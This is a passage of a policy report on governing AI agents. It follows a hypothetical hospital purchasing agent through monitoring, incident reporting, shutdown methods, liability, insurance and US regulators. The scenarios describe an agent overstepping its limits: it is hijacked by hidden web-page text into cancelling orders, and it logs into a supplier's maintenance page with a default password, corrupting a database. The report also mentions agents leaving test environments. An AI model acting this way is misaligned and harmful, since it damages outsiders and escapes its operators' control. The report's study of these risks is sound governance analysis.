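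NIST examined the wider state of monitoring in a March 2026 report known as AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and by specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the hospital might check |
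|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the agent still orders the right quantities |
| Operational | Whether its servers and connections keep working |
| Human factors | Whether staff understand what it is doing |
| Security | Whether anyone has hijacked or misused it |
| Compliance | Whether its purchases follow procurement law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether many hospitals' agents together cause shortages |

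Participants complained that no trusted standards exist for what to monitor or how. Some didn't know what to do once a monitor had found something odd. Logs are also split across systems. In the hospital's case, the vendor's server records the agent's steps, the payment service records the payments and each supplier records its own cancellations. A shared token number would let investigators match the records.

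Rao and colleagues report what practitioners said and wrote, so their findings don't show how common each problem is. NIST still lists basic questions as open, including how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. A law that required only "adequate monitoring" would therefore have no agreed practice to refer to. Requiring specific records, such as those listed above, would give hospitals and vendors a clearer duty.

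### What each company can see

The model provider has the text the vendor's software sends to the model, including the hidden instruction, and the model's replies requesting each cancellation. If it scans that text, it might recognise the attack. But it may not know whether the cancellations went through or how they affect the hospital.

The vendor can see every tool call and is best placed to notice the same attack at several hospitals. The hospital knows which operations depend on the missing supplies, but it may have no record of the page that caused the trouble unless the vendor shares its log. The cloud host can tell whose servers are running and how much computing power they use, but neither would look unusual at 9:02.

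Combining these partial views is difficult even when everyone wants to help. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also block sharing. The hospital's contract with the vendor should therefore specify which records each side will hand over after an incident.

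Public documents fill few of the gaps. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, using public sources and corrections from developers. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the resulting 240 entries, 135 (56%) had no public information. That share was 66% for business-workflow agents, the group closest to the hospital's, and 44% for chat products. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself and not just its underlying model.

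A safeguard may exist even where the index has no entry for it. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and although they gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, they received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index also excludes agents built for a single field, so the hospital's specialised agent would not appear in it. Still, a hospital comparing products could not learn from public documents how most of these agents performed in safety tests, and would have to demand the results before signing a contract.

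### Monitoring the people who use agents

Logs of an agent's work also record what people do. The purchasing agent's log shows which employee gave each instruction and when, and the log may contain medical information if an order is for one patient's implant. Removing names doesn't fully protect people's privacy. Rao and colleagues note that timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider identify its user. Ansari writes that monitoring individual requests to a model affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs.

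Some model providers protect users by analysing conversations in bulk and publishing only general patterns, but this does little to explain one hospital's 12 cancellations. A better compromise is to keep records of an agent's actions longer than the text it reads and writes. The hospital could keep the record of orders, payments and cancellations for years, as it already does for its accounts. It could delete the full text after, say, 60 days unless an incident occurs, and require two people to approve access before then. After a serious incident, a regulator would receive the relevant part of the log but would have no right to browse the rest.

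### Reporting an incident

Once the hospital has restored its orders, it has to decide whom to tell about the incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity. It found that a reporting system can aim to help an industry learn from incidents or to hold companies responsible for harm, but few do both. Companies are less willing to voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

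The closest existing US model for a mandatory system is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Companies that run critical infrastructure, including healthcare, will have to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported that the agency expected to finish the rule by September, but Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) described it as still pending that month. Bills in Congress and laws abroad contain separate reporting duties for AI.

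A rule that required companies to report only unauthorised access might miss the 12 cancellations, because the agent was authorised to make them. Companies do exploit such gaps. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on state laws that did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data. Companies did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule based on an incident's effects would be harder to avoid. It could cover the loss of essential supplies, payments above a set amount, entry into an outsider's system, and any agent that staff tried and failed to stop.

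Wei and Heim suggest that companies file a short first report on a severe incident, which they can amend as they investigate. A three-day deadline may be soon enough for reporting to a government agency, but not for warning the other 199 hospital groups that use the vendor's agent, since the same web page could hijack theirs within minutes. The hospital should alert the vendor immediately, and the vendor should warn its other customers the same day. Outsiders whose systems an agent has entered need an equally prompt warning. The Australian government did not hear about the Medicare breach for twelve weeks.

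In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. The hospital would probably also call its vendor first. A law requiring vendors to pass on serious reports would make use of this habit. A supporter of central reporting quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* says that governments typically learn of AI failures from the media.

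A full report of the attack would include the hidden text, which another attacker could copy. With ordinary software, researchers often wait to publish a flaw until the maker has fixed it. This works less well for agents because, as Wei and Heim point out, a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to fix than a software flaw. But keeping everything secret would leave other hospitals exposed. To protect themselves, they need only the advice to require approval for cancellations, not the attacker's exact words. The exact text could go to the vendor, the model provider and investigators, while the public gets an account of what happened and what harm it caused.

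### Near misses

If the hospital had required approval for cancellations, an employee might have refused the first one, and nobody would have had to report the attempt. The Foundation for American Innovation wants CAISI to standardise how companies report such near misses as well as actual incidents. Its proposed format would cover blocked attempts and "contained injections", in which hostile instructions reach an agent but other controls prevent harm.

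Near misses are useful because they are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused none. The proportions for AI agents may differ, but a system that collected only serious cases would probably still miss most of the warnings.

Aviation has a widely admired system for collecting incident reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

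US railways copied the design, also with NASA as administrator, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, because AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. The FAA also runs some of its voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

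A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft knows it and can report it personally. With an agent, the only sign of a near miss may be a line in a company's log, so the company has to be willing to look for it and report it. Besides protecting individual employees from punishment, a reporting scheme would need to assure the company that if it voluntarily reports a blocked attack, a regulator won't use the report against it.

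Kesari found that requiring companies to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly because the requirement discouraged unsafe practices. But companies that commented on CISA's draft reporting rule objected that it would send the agency too many low-impact reports and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

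Agents could greatly increase the number of reports. If 200 hospital groups each start the purchasing agent 50 times a day, and a control blocks something in one run out of 100, the vendor would have 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. Most would be repeats of a few attacks. The vendor could instead send a monthly count of each type and report immediately only when an attack is new or gets past one of the controls. Mandatory reports of serious harm and voluntary, confidential reports of near misses would go through separate channels, preferably to separate agencies.

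### Four ways to stop an agent

Different companies can stop the purchasing agent at different points, and each method leaves something running.

| Method | Who can use it | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | The hospital; each supplier can also block the agent | New actions on those accounts | The agent itself, its other accounts, and tokens that suppliers accept until they expire |
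| Stopping the process | The vendor; the hospital, if the product has a stop control | The agent's next step | Orders already sent, other copies and sub-agents |
| Suspending the model account | The model provider | All the vendor's agents that use that account | Agents that the vendor moves to another provider's model |
| Withholding inference compute | The cloud host | Any model on those servers, including an open-weight one | Models on other companies' or private machines |

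For the 12 cancellations, the hospital should first revoke the credential for changing orders, because that stops the damage and affects nobody else. Suspending the vendor's model account would halt purchasing at 200 hospital groups. That would make sense if the attack were spreading and nobody could reach the vendor. The halt might not last, though, because some agents can switch models. Nine of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index explicitly let users choose between model providers.

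Cloud hosts have the least precise control over agents. Ansari describes a proposal by Heim and others to have them keep records and enforce rules for advanced AI. This is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers rent large amounts of computing power for long periods. Inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests, and a cloud host usually can't tell which of them come from the hospital's agent. The host could cut off the vendor's servers, but only the vendor could single out the faulty agent.

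Many products also make it hard for the hospital to act alone. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but four that run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Buyers should insist on separate controls, so that a hospital can stop a purchasing agent without shutting down its appointment-booking agent.

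Stopping an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. Suppose the purchasing agent is replacing a late glove order with one from a faster supplier. If the hospital stops the agent after it cancels the late order but before it places the new one, the hospital has no gloves on order. If the agent stops after placing the new order but before updating the stock database, it may order the same gloves again when it restarts.

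The vendor can prepare for interruptions by having the agent confirm the new order before cancelling the old one, and by giving each order a unique number so that the supplier rejects duplicates. After an emergency stop, the hospital also needs a list of unfinished tasks and an employee who can complete them by hand. Staff should save the agent's memory and logs before restarting it, or they may lose the evidence of what went wrong.

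### Metered compute licences

Another proposal would make an agent stop unless someone renewed its permission to run. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, August 2026) sets out a mathematical model of such a system. An agent would run on chips that require a signed licence. The licence would name the model, set a budget in a unit the chip can count, such as tokens or running time, and give an expiry date. When the budget ran out or the licence expired, the chip would stop running the agent without having to contact anyone.

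The people whom the agent affects would decide whether to renew the licence. They would receive a special currency and could spend it for or against the agent. To keep one large contributor from dominating, the model adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the result:

**support = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²**

If five supporters contribute 4 units each, their support is (5 × √4)² = 100. A single opponent who contributes 36 units counts for (√36)² = 36, although the supporters contributed only 20 units in total. The agent needs a larger margin of support to start than to continue, which prevents it from switching on and off after every small change of opinion. More support gives the agent more computing power, up to a safety limit that the participants cannot raise.

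Chandra and colleagues restrict the model to a narrow class of agents. The affected community must be identifiable and have a legitimate claim to decide, and people must really disagree about the agent. The agent must run repeatedly, and its effects must be reversible and grow with the computing power it uses. Someone must also be able to establish afterwards whether it caused harm. An agent that allocates electricity on a city's grid fits well. The model excludes personal assistants, general consumer chatbots, weapons and anything else that could do irreversible damage.

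This kind of licence is poorly suited to the hospital's purchasing agent. An order for $5 million takes about as many tokens as one for $500, so limiting tokens would not limit the money at risk. If each run uses 50,000 tokens, a licence for 50 runs a day would allow 2.5 million tokens a day, and the 12 cancellations would use only a small part of that. The renewal vote would not help either, because it takes place once per licence period and the cancellations took two minutes.

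Even for suitable agents, the chip features are still prototypes. Whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority over the agent. A chip can prove which model ran, but not whether it hurt anyone. Chandra and colleagues identify manipulation as the main open problem, since an agent might influence the people who vote on it. They also argue that a vote to halt an agent should lead to a pause and a review rather than an instant shutdown. A pause and review suits a dispute over how a city's agent distributes electricity, but someone would still need to be able to cut the agent's access at once if it began switching off the wrong substations.

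## Legal liability for what agents do

After an agent is shut down, someone still has to pay for the damage it has done, and courts decide who. The prospect of liability can also make companies more careful beforehand, even if no regulator knows about their agents. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage to an outsider, an expected cost of $20,000 a year. A $5,000 safeguard that cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce that cost by $15,000. A company that expected to pay for the damage would therefore buy the safeguard.

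This works only if the company that could prevent the harm is also the one that pays. With agents, they are often different companies.

### A claim over a damaged database

Suppose a supplier's website limits how many prices a visitor can check. The hospital's purchasing agent, still looking for cheaper gloves, finds a maintenance page, logs in with a default password and removes the limit. This corrupts the supplier's order database, so the supplier cannot take orders for three days and loses $600,000. Nobody at the hospital, the vendor or the model provider told the agent to do this.

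The supplier's simplest claim is for breach of contract. The hospital accepted the website's terms when it opened its account, and those terms probably forbid tampering. To win this claim, the supplier would not usually have to prove that the hospital was careless. But the supplier has no contract with the vendor or the model provider, so it can bring this claim only against the hospital.

The hospital might reply that it authorised the agent to buy gloves, not to log in to a maintenance page. Agency law deals with such disputes between people. As Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains, a business is responsible for an act if it gave the agent authority, if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe it had, or if it knowingly accepted the benefits afterwards. None of these grounds clearly covers the login.

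However, software may not count as an agent in law at all, even though *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) draws on agency law to analyse AI agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the other. Software cannot consent, so on a strict reading the purchasing agent is a tool. This makes the hospital's position worse, because it cannot easily argue that a tool exceeded its authority.

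A Canadian tribunal took a similar approach in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, according to Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026).

Agency law could also make the vendor liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which supplied software for screening job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The legal agent in that theory is the company rather than the software, and a company can consent to the role and pay damages.

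A negligence claim could name all three companies. The supplier would have to prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, described these requirements to a congressional panel, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*. The hospital may have ignored alerts, and the vendor may have let the agent try passwords it had not been given. The model provider may have known that its model tends to get around obstacles and failed to warn the vendor. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the supplier would want to show that its corrupted data counts as damaged property.

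Product liability would let the supplier sue the vendor without a contract between them, if the court accepts that the agent is a product and finds it defective or sold without adequate warnings. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that agents resemble traditional products more than people usually assume. This argument fits the vendor well, since it sold a finished agent that could break into a stranger's website. It is weaker against the model provider, because the maker of a sound component is generally not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. The two companies would therefore dispute whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

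### Contracts that return the loss to the hospital

If the hospital pays the supplier $600,000, it will try to recover the money from the vendor. If their contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $60,000, the hospital still loses $540,000. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many businesses still use agents under contracts written for passive, predictable software. Newer terms can be harsher on customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

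Customers may try to get around liability caps. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each and instead buys one chair 1,000 times. The customer could claim that the provider was grossly negligent, which might allow the customer to recover more than the cap.

Leaving some of the loss with the hospital makes sense, because the hospital chose the agent's permissions. But if the hospital bears nearly all of it, the vendor has little reason to fix a flaw that affects all 200 of its customers. The model provider may have even less reason. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, Just Security, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". The supplier, for example, has no contract with the model provider, the component rule may defeat its product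 claim, and the provider's terms may stop the vendor from passing the loss back.

### Intent without a mind

Some legal claims depend on what a person meant or knew, and an AI agent does not have intentions in the way a person does. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that tests of intention might therefore make the use of AI immune from liability. They propose applying objective standards to the people and companies behind the software. A court would ask whether the vendor took reasonable care when it designed the agent.

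Daniel Gervais and John Nay would keep the concept of intent but let courts infer it from a system's behaviour, much as they already attribute intent to corporations. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* lists their five factors: how far the system went beyond its instructions, whether it kept trying to get around obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where the company deployed it. The purchasing agent scores highly on the first two. But persistence is evidence about the agent, and a court would still have to decide which company should be liable. Ayres and Balkin's approach handles this better because it examines each company's choices.

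Computer-crime law is harder to adapt. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or to have knowingly sent something that damaged it. Victims can also sue under the act, but they must prove a violation. Neither the hospital employee who asked for cheap gloves nor the vendor's engineers intended a break-in. A prosecutor would have a much easier case against someone who told an agent to hack the supplier.

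In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack something, according to Dickinson Wright. Participants in a panel reported by Keith warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer whose agent broke the law. Some criminal statutes require recklessness rather than intent, which would be a sensible middle course. A vendor would be reckless if it kept selling an agent that it knew had tried stolen passwords, but might not be if the agent had never done so before.

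California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff would still have to prove negligence, a defect or another ground for the claim.

### Finding the responsible company

If the purchasing agent calls a second company's price-comparison agent, and that agent calls a third company's network tool, the supplier may not know whom to sue. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, points out that California's law does not settle which company is responsible when several companies' systems interact. The component rule assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, but here software chose them during the task. Courts can divide damages among several wrongdoers, but they need records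 of how the agents interacted to do so fairly. She would therefore require systems to keep such records before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

Industry guidelines also do not agree on who is responsible for an agent's behaviour, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI*, which compares those from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the Cloud Security Alliance and the industry group CoSAI. Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for the agent's actions, while the Cloud Security Alliance gives final responsibility to an "Agent Owner", who cannot delegate it.

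In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the home internet. Seventeen copies of the assistant and several other companies' agents start work. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that authorised the change.

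Arbel and colleagues want every AI action to be traceable to a human, which they call "thin" identity. Agent identifiers could provide much of this traceability. They also want a "thick" identity that separates AI agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can punish the right one. Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, sign contracts and be a defendant, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. The AI managers would have a reason to avoid causing harm, because damages would use up money they need for computing power.

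This depends on AI systems responding to losses much as companies do, and there is little evidence that they do. Kolt doubts that conventional incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions very quickly. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations have acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law. The supplier needs an identifiable defendant with money, and the hospital and the vendor are already legal persons.

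### Agents designed to obey the law

A human buyer who broke into a supplier's website could go to prison, even if a manager had ordered it. Agency law relies on agents having their own duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot simply hire someone to do its illegal work. Software has no such duty. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose "law-following AI", which developers would design to refuse illegal actions even when these would benefit the user. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal and cites DeMott and Han to support extending the principal–agent framework, with adjustments, to artificial agents.

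The purchasing agent would then decline to use the default password, even though nobody at the hospital had thought to forbid it. This is an advantage over a list of permissions, which covers only what its writers foresaw. The market may not supply such agents on its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe, and notes that society has not rejected them.

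But the law is often unclear. An agent might have to judge whether copying a competitor's prices is lawful in two countries, and a cautious agent could refuse legitimate work. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that lawmakers wrote existing rules for humans, so agents could obey them and still do harm by acting quickly or in large numbers. Agents can also break rules they know, as some did in the Hugging Face attack. Designing agents to follow the law is therefore most useful for clear prohibitions, and as a supplement to limits that agents cannot override.

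### What insurance covers

After the supplier's database fails, the supplier's own cyber insurance may pay first. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that typical policies cover unauthorised access by a person or a program, and can pay for restoring data and for lost business. The hospital's cyber policy, by contrast, will not automatically cover damage to someone else's system, and its liability policy will generally require a wrongful act by the hospital. The hospital might therefore be uninsured if its agent acted unexpectedly and no human mistake can be identified.

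Many insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risk. According to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, this "silent" coverage accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk. Insurers that haven't priced the risk can't offer a hospital lower premiums for limiting its agent's access.

### Harms that liability handles badly

Liability works best when someone can calculate the loss, find the defendant and collect the money. Harms that threaten national security often fail one of these conditions.

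Some losses are larger than the liable party can pay. Suppose a vendor with $10 million in assets sells an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage across many hospitals. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the vendor can lose only its $10 million, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year. A $100,000 safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500,000 a year but the vendor's expected loss by only $5,000, so the vendor would not buy it.

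Strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it took reasonable care, would not change this calculation, but compulsory insurance could. If the vendor had to carry $300 million of cover, a premium that matched the risk would be at least $300,000 a year. Halving the risk would then save the vendor $150,000, more than the safeguard costs. The panel that Keith reported discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which American nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident. AI would be harder to insure, because one hijacking method could produce claims from 200 hospitals on the same day.

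Other harms are caused by people whom nobody can sue. The state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage will not pay damages in an American court. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the Harvard lecturer Jordi Weinstock compares an agent with a known owner to a Pomeranian and an agent without an owner to a wolf, whose victim has nobody to sue. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes holding whoever runs a model responsible for its actions, even if the model is open-weight. That rule would cover a hospital or a cloud company, but it would achieve little when the attacker runs the model. Insurance may not help the victim either, because cyber policies now widely exclude state-sponsored attacks, according to Stewarts.

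Strict liability is more useful against a known company that has the money to pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a core dispute over whether liability should be strict or apply only to failures to take reasonable precautions. Strict liability would spare the supplier from working out which safeguard the vendor had neglected, which is hard to do from outside. Careful vendors would bear the cost too, and some small ones might leave the market. A reasonable compromise would be to apply strict liability only where an agent enters or damages an outsider's system, because the outsider never agreed to the risk.

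Neither approach helps if the harm never reaches a court. A defence contractor may never discover that its agent copied files to a foreign intelligence service, and a court would struggle to put a price on the lost secrets. Liability can even discourage vendors from testing their agents for such problems, because recording a flaw creates evidence for a future claimant.

A safe harbour would reduce that fear by protecting companies that meet a set standard. Ayres and Balkin suggest a version for copyright, in which a court would consider whether an AI company had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement instead of judging every output. For agents, a vendor could gain protection from negligence claims by using separate accounts, keeping logs, testing against hijacking and promptly warning anyone whose system its agent enters. However, companies might do only what the standard requires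 even after attackers change their methods, and victims might go unpaid. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by giving the protection an expiry date and requiring protected vendors to carry insurance that pays victims regardless of fault. They should also withdraw the protection from any company that conceals an incident.

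## Which United States institutions could regulate agents

A safe harbour for careful vendors would need an institution to write a standard, check that vendors meet it and withdraw the protection from those that don't. No federal agency has that job for AI agents. Several have authority over some agents, usually because of the industry an agent works in or the information it handles.

| Institution | What it can do today | Whom it can reach | What it would need a new law to do |
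|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST, including CAISI** | Write standards; test models by agreement | Companies that volunteer; federal agencies, which must follow some NIST standards | Compel a test, or make its agent standards binding on companies |
| **CISA** | Order fixes to government systems; advise everyone else | Federal civilian agencies; critical infrastructure, once its incident-reporting rule is final | Order a private hospital or vendor to restrict an agent |
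| **National Security Agency (NSA)** | Set security requirements for military and intelligence systems; assess models' hacking ability under the June executive order | Operators of those systems; developers that volunteer | Demand models before release, or supervise civilian companies |
| **Commerce and State departments** | License exports of chips, dual-use technology and weapons data | Exporters | Regulate an agent's conduct where nothing is exported |
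| **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Most businesses, but not banks or most nonprofits | Require agents to register, or fine most first offenders who broke no specific rule |
| **Financial regulators** | Examine banks and many of their service providers | Banks and those providers | Supervise a model provider that has no link to a bank |
| **Health regulators** | Enforce security rules for patient data; set conditions for hospitals that take Medicare; review medical devices | Hospitals, insurers, device makers, and companies that handle patient data for them | Supervise the vendor of a purchasing agent that handles no patient data |
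| **Energy regulators** | Enforce reliability and cybersecurity standards | Operators of the high-voltage grid | Impose duties directly on software vendors |
| **State attorneys general** | Sue under consumer-protection law; enforce state AI laws | Companies that do business in the state | Require safeguards that no state statute yet covers |

### Expertise, speed and overlap

CAISI has published tests of agent hijacking since January 2025, but it can't make a company hand over an agent for testing. Sector regulators tend to have more authority but less technical expertise. A health regulator knows which cancelled deliveries would endanger patients, but it may not have staff who can work out why a model followed instructions in hidden text. The NSA understands attackers well, but a hospital might hesitate to share its purchasing logs with an intelligence agency.

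These institutions also work at different speeds. CISA can give federal civilian agencies a few days to fix a serious flaw. Rules for private companies take much longer. More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, CISA still hadn't finished its reporting rule. The hospital's agent cancelled 12 orders in two minutes, too fast for any regulator to step in, but a regulator can make the hospital and the vendor prepare for such a case in advance.

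Government agencies have overlapping powers over the hospital but limited power over its vendor. After a serious hijacking, the hospital might have to deal with CISA, the health department and its state's attorney general. The vendor would mainly face the FTC and state attorneys general, which usually act after something has gone wrong. So nobody routinely inspects the vendor, even though it is best placed to fix the fault for all 200 of its customers.

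Some existing powers may cover more than they seem to. The health department can set requirements for hospitals that treat Medicare patients if the requirements protect patients' health and safety. The Supreme Court allowed a staff vaccination rule on that basis in 2022. The department could probably use the same power to require human approval before an agent cancels blood products, but it would have a much weaker case for using it to limit how much a hospital overpays for gloves.

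### Export rules on what a model writes

Export law may already cover some of what models and agents produce. The State Department controls exports of technical data about weapons, and the Commerce Department controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of rules apply to text and code from an AI model, because the legal definitions depend on what the information is, so a missile-guidance schematic is controlled whether an engineer or a model produces it.

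The article draws on tests by the Law Reform Institute, whose staff worked with a specialist in weapons-export rules. They asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to get around safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapons. The tests were a proof of concept, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right.

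Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public. But a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and replying to one user doesn't count as publishing it. The rules also depend on the recipient's nationality and location. Sending a file to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while sending the same file to a Russian in Russia may be illegal. A model usually can't verify a user's nationality or location, since users can lie about both.

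The hardest question is who counts as the exporter. Just Security concludes that when the same company developed the model and gave the user access, that company is most plausibly the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so a company could be liable even if a user tricked its model.

With agents, several companies may share those roles. Suppose a defence contractor uses a purchasing agent like the hospital's, and the agent emails a controlled radar drawing to a foreign supplier to get a quote. The contractor looks like the exporter, because it owned the drawing and gave the agent access to email. If the agent had instead sent a new design produced by the model, the contractor, the vendor and the model provider could each blame the others. Neither department has issued authoritative guidance on model outputs.

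Guidance would be easier to write for the stolen or misdirected drawing, because the contractor can label controlled files and have ordinary software stop the agent from sending them abroad. Newly generated information is harder, because classifying it can take an expert hours. Just Security favours strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, since blanket blocking would cripple US models while Chinese competitors operated without comparable limits. That seems right for newly generated information, but the contractor would have no excuse for letting an agent send out files that the contractor had already marked as controlled.

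### Investigations and the White House accord

Agencies can investigate AI companies without a new statute. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission had opened an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. California has also subpoenaed OpenAI. Neither the inquiry nor the subpoena is a finding of wrongdoing. Investigators can demand internal records that a company would not otherwise publish, such as the logs of an agent that left its test environment.

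The day before the FTC's confirmation, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but the FTC might still bring a deception claim against a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as deception.

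The accord also doesn't cover the companies involved in many agent failures, such as the hospital and its vendor, which did not sign it. Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had written to Senate leaders that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It wanted mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits.

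### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in early September 2026. It comes closer than any other federal bill to regulating agents where they are deployed. NIST would have a year to write standards for finding the agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would help organisations keep a continuous inventory of agents and check an agent's origin with more than "a vendor's word".

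The standards in Gottheimer's bill would be voluntary for most organisations, as Sabin (2026) points out in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The bill has no test for agents and no authority that issues or suspends licences. It would therefore do much less than Gottheimer suggested when he told the news agency IANS that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". He also compared agents with cars that need number plates and insurance. The standards would help with identification, but the bill's published outline includes no insurance requirement.

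Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. A private hospital could ignore the standards, but vendors that sell to the government might extend them to other customers, as might happen with the Pentagon's planned security framework.

Lawler supports the bill because slowing AI development would do nothing about agents already at work. A pause, he told IANS, "does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network or a utility system". He is right that controls on new models leave that gap, but voluntary standards would fill it only where a buyer insists on them. Some of the bill's supporters also stand to gain. Palo Alto Networks sells network security, and Infoblox, whose business is the internet's domain name system, praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system. Their support shows that the standards are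 commercially practical, but it is little evidence of whether they are sufficient.

### The AI AGENT Act

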